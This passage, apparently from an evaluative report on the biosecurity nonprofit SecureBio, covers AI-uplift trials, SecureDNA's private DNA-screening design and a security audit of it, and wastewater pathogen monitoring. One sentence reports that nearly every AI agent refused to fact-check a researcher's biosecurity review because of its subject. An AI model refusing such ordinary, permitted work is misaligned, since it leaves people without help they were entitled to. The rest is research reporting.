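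In three new evaluations run by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, and it fell short of OpenAI's provisional danger threshold in all three. A model can therefore diagnose a failed experiment better than every tested virologist and still be unreliable at forecasting new results.

### Who has used the tests

Mueller and Donoughe wrote that all the leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had cited SecureBio's evaluations in model documentation or risk frameworks. These citations do not show that the results changed the developers' decisions. The clearest public case of such an effect is xAI, which received the VCT results before publication. The Center for AI Safety credited the VCT paper with prompting new safeguards at xAI, although in its framework, as Chow quoted it, the company promised only to "potentially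 utilize" some of them.

SecureBio's work on training data may have had a more direct effect. SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of that data. Mueller and Donoughe reported that these lists directly influenced the design of several leading models, which they did not name. Filtering training data takes effect before anyone can misuse a model and, unlike a content filter, still has some effect after the model's weights become public.

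By early 2026, SecureBio had a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a part in an EU AI Office contract for biological evaluations. It had also briefed US officials who work on export controls. Speakers referred to the VCT throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biosecurity.

### Trials with people

The best way to find out what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. Active Site, a research organisation, did this in a laboratory with 153 novices, who attempted tasks resembling part of a virologist's work. One group had AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Active Site registered its plan in advance and kept the investigators from knowing who was in which group. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the trial one of the two most rigorous attempts so far to study the risk empirically.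 Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, who ran it, estimated that novices with AI did 1.42 times as well across the tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit.

Novices gain far more from AI models on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them across eight benchmarks. Those with the models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. Together, the two trials support Ho and Berg's earlier objection, because AI help greatly improved written answers but produced at most an uncertain gain in the laboratory.

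A small trial by Reflection AI found a similar gap without laboratory work. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Half used Reflection's model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Both models had scored more than twice the expert average on the text questions of VCT-v2, yet 17 of the 20 participants' plans scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to establish that and had no group working without a model. One participant using Kimi K3 scored 56, far above everyone else, and for assessing the risk of rare catastrophes that result matters more than the median of zero.

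The trials have other limits. The models in Active Site's study were more than a year old by late 2026. Its participants were beginners, and trained biologists may gain more because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with PhDs on planning tasks in 2026, and those with its model averaged 0.64, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

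Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in biodefence, reviewed several hundred papers, with the gap between test scores and danger as his main theme. He introduced the review in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). When he asked AI agents to check his facts, nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. They found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

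SecureBio accepts much of the objection. Mueller and Donoughe called the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk "an open question" and made it a priority for 2026. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio acknowledged that biological harm, unlike a cyberattack, requires someone to obtain materials and do physical work. It therefore does not expect any single score to show when a model becomes dangerous. It argues that governments should prepare before the evidence is conclusive, because otherwise they will have to improvise when a worrying model appears. It asked the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, to support common standards for such tests, and to keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

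## DNA synthesis screening and pathogen detection, 2019 to 2026

When Founders Pledge recommended SecureBio, testing AI models was a small part of its work. In 2023 about 90 per cent of its programme spending went to two older projects, SecureDNA for DNA screening and the Nucleic Acid Observatory for early warning.

### SecureBio's part in SecureDNA

SecureDNA is older than SecureBio. According to SecureDNA's *Securing Global Biotechnology*, biologists, cryptographers and policy analysts from many countries came together in 2019 to design a screening system that every DNA manufacturer could use for free. SecureDNA is now a foundation in Basel with its own board. OnlineInfo.ch's *SecureDNA*, which draws on the Swiss commercial register, lists the foundation's purpose as developing, maintaining and promoting screening software. The foundation may delegate its tasks to other organisations.

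In practice, SecureBio did much of the work on SecureDNA. It listed SecureDNA among its own projects in its tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The figures below come from Siviq, a website that compiles US nonprofits' tax returns.

| SecureBio programme | Spending in 2023 | Spending in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | $1,342,801 | $1,135,237 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $752,022 | $1,454,990 |
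| AI and biological risk | At most $120,418 | $748,527 |
| Germicidal light | $108,255 | None listed |
| Protective equipment | Included in the AI figure | $47,305 |

The 2023 figure for AI is SecureBio's programme spending minus the totals for the three programmes reported separately. AI spending then grew quickly, but the amount spent in all of 2024 was only about what SecureBio's staff had told SoGive six months of the work would cost.

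Much of the SecureDNA money probably went to programmers. SecureBio's four highest-paid contractors were all software developers in 2023, when they received about $797,000 in total, and in 2024, when they received about $576,000. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), the main technical account of SecureDNA, lists the four contractors from the 2024 return among its authors and gives their affiliation as the foundation.

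The two organisations also shared leaders. Esvelt was president of the foundation's board while he was a director of SecureBio, but he has since left that board. OnlineInfo.ch's *Müller Benjamin David* lists a Benjamin Müller of London as the foundation's president since 2025. He is probably Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director. This overlap may explain why 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, described SecureDNA as one of SecureBio's key initiatives.

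No public record shows Founders Pledge money reaching the foundation. SecureBio made no grants in 2023, and its only grant in 2024 was $97,000 to the University of California, Irvine, for research. But Founders Pledge's money could have paid for SecureDNA's software without leaving SecureBio. The Aphorism Foundation's 2023 gift to SecureBio was for general support, as was Founders Pledge's donation that year, and Baum and colleagues thank Aphorism for supporting SecureDNA through SecureBio. They do not name Founders Pledge among their funders, which is some evidence that its money went elsewhere.

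If SecureBio had spread Founders Pledge's two donations evenly across all its spending in those years, about $349,000 of the $890,159 would have gone to SecureDNA. The true amount could be zero, because other donors' gifts may have covered the project's costs. SecureBio also ended 2023 with $3.6 million in cash, more than it spent that year, so it may not have used the first donation until later.

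SecureDNA's separate legal status therefore explains less of its absence from the recommendation than it might seem to. Founders Pledge used AI work as its example of Delay, even though SecureBio was spending at least eleven times as much on DNA screening as on AI.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

A DNA order can be a trade secret, so customers do not want outsiders to read it. The list of hazards may need protection too, because adding a newly discovered threat to a public list would draw attention to it. SecureDNA has to check the order against the list without revealing either.

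First, the DNA company's software splits the ordered sequence into every overlapping piece of a fixed length. Suppose a customer orders 300 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and the pieces are 30 long. The first piece covers positions 1 to 30, the second covers 2 to 31, and the last covers 271 to 300, for a total of 271 pieces. The software repeats this with pieces of 42 nucleotides, which gives 259 more, and with short stretches of the proteins the DNA could encode.

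Next, the system turns each piece into a code with a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Identical pieces always produce identical codes, so the system can compare codes instead of DNA. Because the pieces are short, anyone who could run the calculation freely could try it on huge numbers of possible pieces and look up which one produced a given code. SecureDNA prevents this by making the calculation depend on a secret key, which neither the DNA company nor the operator of the hazard database holds.

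Separate computers called keyservers apply the key without seeing the DNA. In a standard form of this technique, the company converts a piece of the DNA into a number *m*, picks a random number *b*, and sends the keyserver *m* to the power *b*, which disguises *m*. The keyserver raises what it receives to the power *k*, the secret key, and sends back the result. The company then undoes *b* to get *m* to the power *k*, which is the code. The company never learns the key, because the calculation uses a special kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to find *k*.

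A single keyserver would be an obvious target, so SecureDNA divides the key into shares held by several servers. With five servers, for example, any three could do the calculation together, but any two would hold no useful information about the key. SecureDNA changes the shares regularly, so an attacker would have to break into three servers before the next change. The keyservers also limit the number of requests they answer, which stops anyone from reconstructing the hazard list by testing huge numbers of DNA pieces.

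Finally, the company sends the codes to the database, which stores the hazards in the same coded form. The database replies with an acceptance, an alert or a denial. A large DNA company can treat the reply as advice, but it is final on a benchtop machine, which makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The company gets a signed and dated record of the check, which could help it show later that it screened responsibly. A laboratory with permission to work on a listed pathogen can attach a certificate from its biosafety officer and receive the DNA without delay.

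Orders are largely private, but even when nothing matches, the database operator can see an order's length and possibly whether it shares pieces with other orders. Baum and colleagues wrote that every hazard in the database was already public, so in 2024 keeping the list secret was mainly a precaution for future threats.

### The 2024 test

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The sequences contained over 67 million nucleotides, about 61 million for biological research and 6 million for storing data in DNA. More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed. The system would have denied about 0.4 per cent and allowed a slightly larger share with an alert to the companies.

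The team examined every flagged gene and found no random false alarms, in which the system mistakes unrelated DNA for a hazard. A customer might define false alarms more broadly. Nearly two-fifths of the denied genes came from close relatives of a listed hazard rather than from a regulated or potential pandemic pathogen. Almost all of these relatives can cause disease in people or animals, so a denial may be reasonable, but it would still hinder a researcher with a legitimate order. The team estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be denied.

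SecureDNA's designers had earlier predicted about one random false alarm worldwide in 2030, when they expected demand to reach a quadrillion nucleotides a year. The test was far too small to confirm such a low rate. Even if all 150,000 sequences were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 50,000 with no false alarms found. The result does show that false alarms are rare enough for automatic screening to be practical, which matters because other systems rely on experts to review doubtful matches.

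It does not show how often SecureDNA misses a hazard, since these were ordinary commercial orders. The team tested that separately, partly with sequences from every species on the US, EU and Australia Group control lists. (The Australia Group is a forum of countries that coordinates export controls.)

The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run, and Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware would be enough to screen the world's DNA synthesis orders for five years. Persuading companies to use the system is a greater obstacle than its cost.

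### Adoption and rules in 2026

SecureBio reported in its 2023 tax return that SecureDNA had released an early version, tested it with major manufacturers and worked with leading companies in the United States and China. The 2024 description is nearly identical, including the preparations for a public beta launch. Neither return lists a company that screens its routine orders with SecureDNA, so they are evidence of trials but not of wide use.

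Many companies screen by other means. Baum and colleagues cited an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily monitor 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), also gives a figure of 80 per cent, but for the share of commercial providers that must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. Because the first figure is a share of DNA and the second a share of companies, the industry could reach one without the other if a few large companies make most of the DNA.

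US rules have been weak and unstable. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. On 30 October 2023, the day before Founders Pledge published its recommendation, an executive order on AI led to a stronger policy. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the resulting April 2024 framework, which was to make anyone buying synthetic DNA with federal life-science funding use only suppliers that screened. The framework did not cover purchases with private money. The center's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* notes that the government rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

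The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* credits the Trump administration with speeding up the move towards comprehensive requirements. But in June 2026, life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials were among those who signed GEN's *Open Letter*, which called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

Export-control lists restrict international trade in dangerous pathogens and toxins, but they do not by themselves oblige companies to screen domestic orders. SecureDNA labels hazards by region so that companies can follow local rules. The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention screening, but Baum and colleagues argue that it may already oblige its members to require screening if screening is free, because it commits them to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons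 on their territory.

IBBIS, which Founders Pledge recommended for work on screening, and SecureDNA both offer tools that could make a screening requirement easier to meet. A mandatory tool would also have to be secure, and the most detailed outside examination of SecureDNA found problems. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues presented that examination, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, at NDSS 2026, a computer-security conference. The main problem was that SecureDNA's servers did not properly verify who was contacting them, which could weaken the protection of the hazard list under some conditions. The system also had a weakness in how it tied replies to requests, though the existing software did not allow the situation in which it would matter. The researchers did not break the cryptography.

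SecureDNA responded with version 1.1.0, which uses the replacement protocol that Sherman and colleagues proposed to correct the main fault. The fault probably did little practical harm if the list still held only public hazards, but it would have mattered more once scientists began adding secret ones. The episode also supports SecureDNA's decision to publish most of its code, which helped the researchers work out how the system operated.

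Screening will not stop every attempt, and Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to make it gradually less effective. SecureBio's staff told SoGive something similar in 2024 but defended screening as a way to buy time.

### Looking for unknown pathogens

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, is the part of SecureBio that would be useful if prevention failed. Founders Pledge cited it in its recommendation and helped fund SecureBio's detection research.

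The Observatory uses metagenomic sequencing on wastewater and nasal swabs. Laboratory staff extract the genetic material from a sample, and a machine reads a short stretch from each end of every fragment, producing a read pair. Software then searches the results for warning signs, such as a sequence that appears engineered or one whose share of the sample grows exponentially from week to week. Exponential growth could reveal something spreading even if nobody recognises it.

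Most of the genetic material in wastewater is unrelated to human disease, so the method needs a very large amount of sequencing. For example, if one in ten billion fragments came from a virus, then out of 80 billion read pairs, about eight would come from the virus. Swabs contain much less unrelated material, but someone has to collect them from individual people.

In 2023 the team sampled wastewater from a major US airport and from one of the country's largest treatment plants. It also published a paper on how the amount of a pathogen in a sample relates to the number of people infected, a relationship that determines how much sequencing is needed. Another paper described virus-like particles the team had built to test how well wastewater monitoring works. In 2024 the team moved on to monitoring city sewage and wastewater from aircraft at selected airports, and its spending nearly doubled.

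In 2023, alongside its work on unknown threats, the team began a pilot project to look for specific pathogens because it expected quicker results. This was a sensible step for a young programme, though it departed from the threat-agnostic approach that Founders Pledge favoured.

By the summer of 2026, SecureBio had greatly expanded its wastewater sequencing with partners in the CASPER network. It had also added nasal swabs, validated software for finding engineered sequences and begun using an AI system to analyse suspicious results. SecureBio considered the basic method proven, but not its speed, so the OpenAI Foundation's grant is mainly meant to cut the wait for results from fourteen days to three. SecureBio also plans to increase sequencing to an average of 80 billion read pairs a week and collect swabs in three more cities.

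The eleven days could matter a great deal. If infections double every three days, about thirteen times as many people will have caught the virus by day fourteen as by day three, or about three times as many if infections double every week. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, more laboratory automation and better use of computing power, which makes the goal more believable than if it depended on a scientific breakthrough.

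SecureBio has not finished testing whether its process systematically misses any class of virus, and it plans to have its own staff and outside consultants look for gaps that an attacker might exploit. In announcing the grant, it cited no case in which its system had found a new outbreak before doctors did. That may only mean that no suitable outbreak has occurred, but the system has not yet had this most convincing kind of test. SecureBio also expects that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money than this grant provides, and it hopes that the coming year's work will give governments and donors a clearer idea of the cost.
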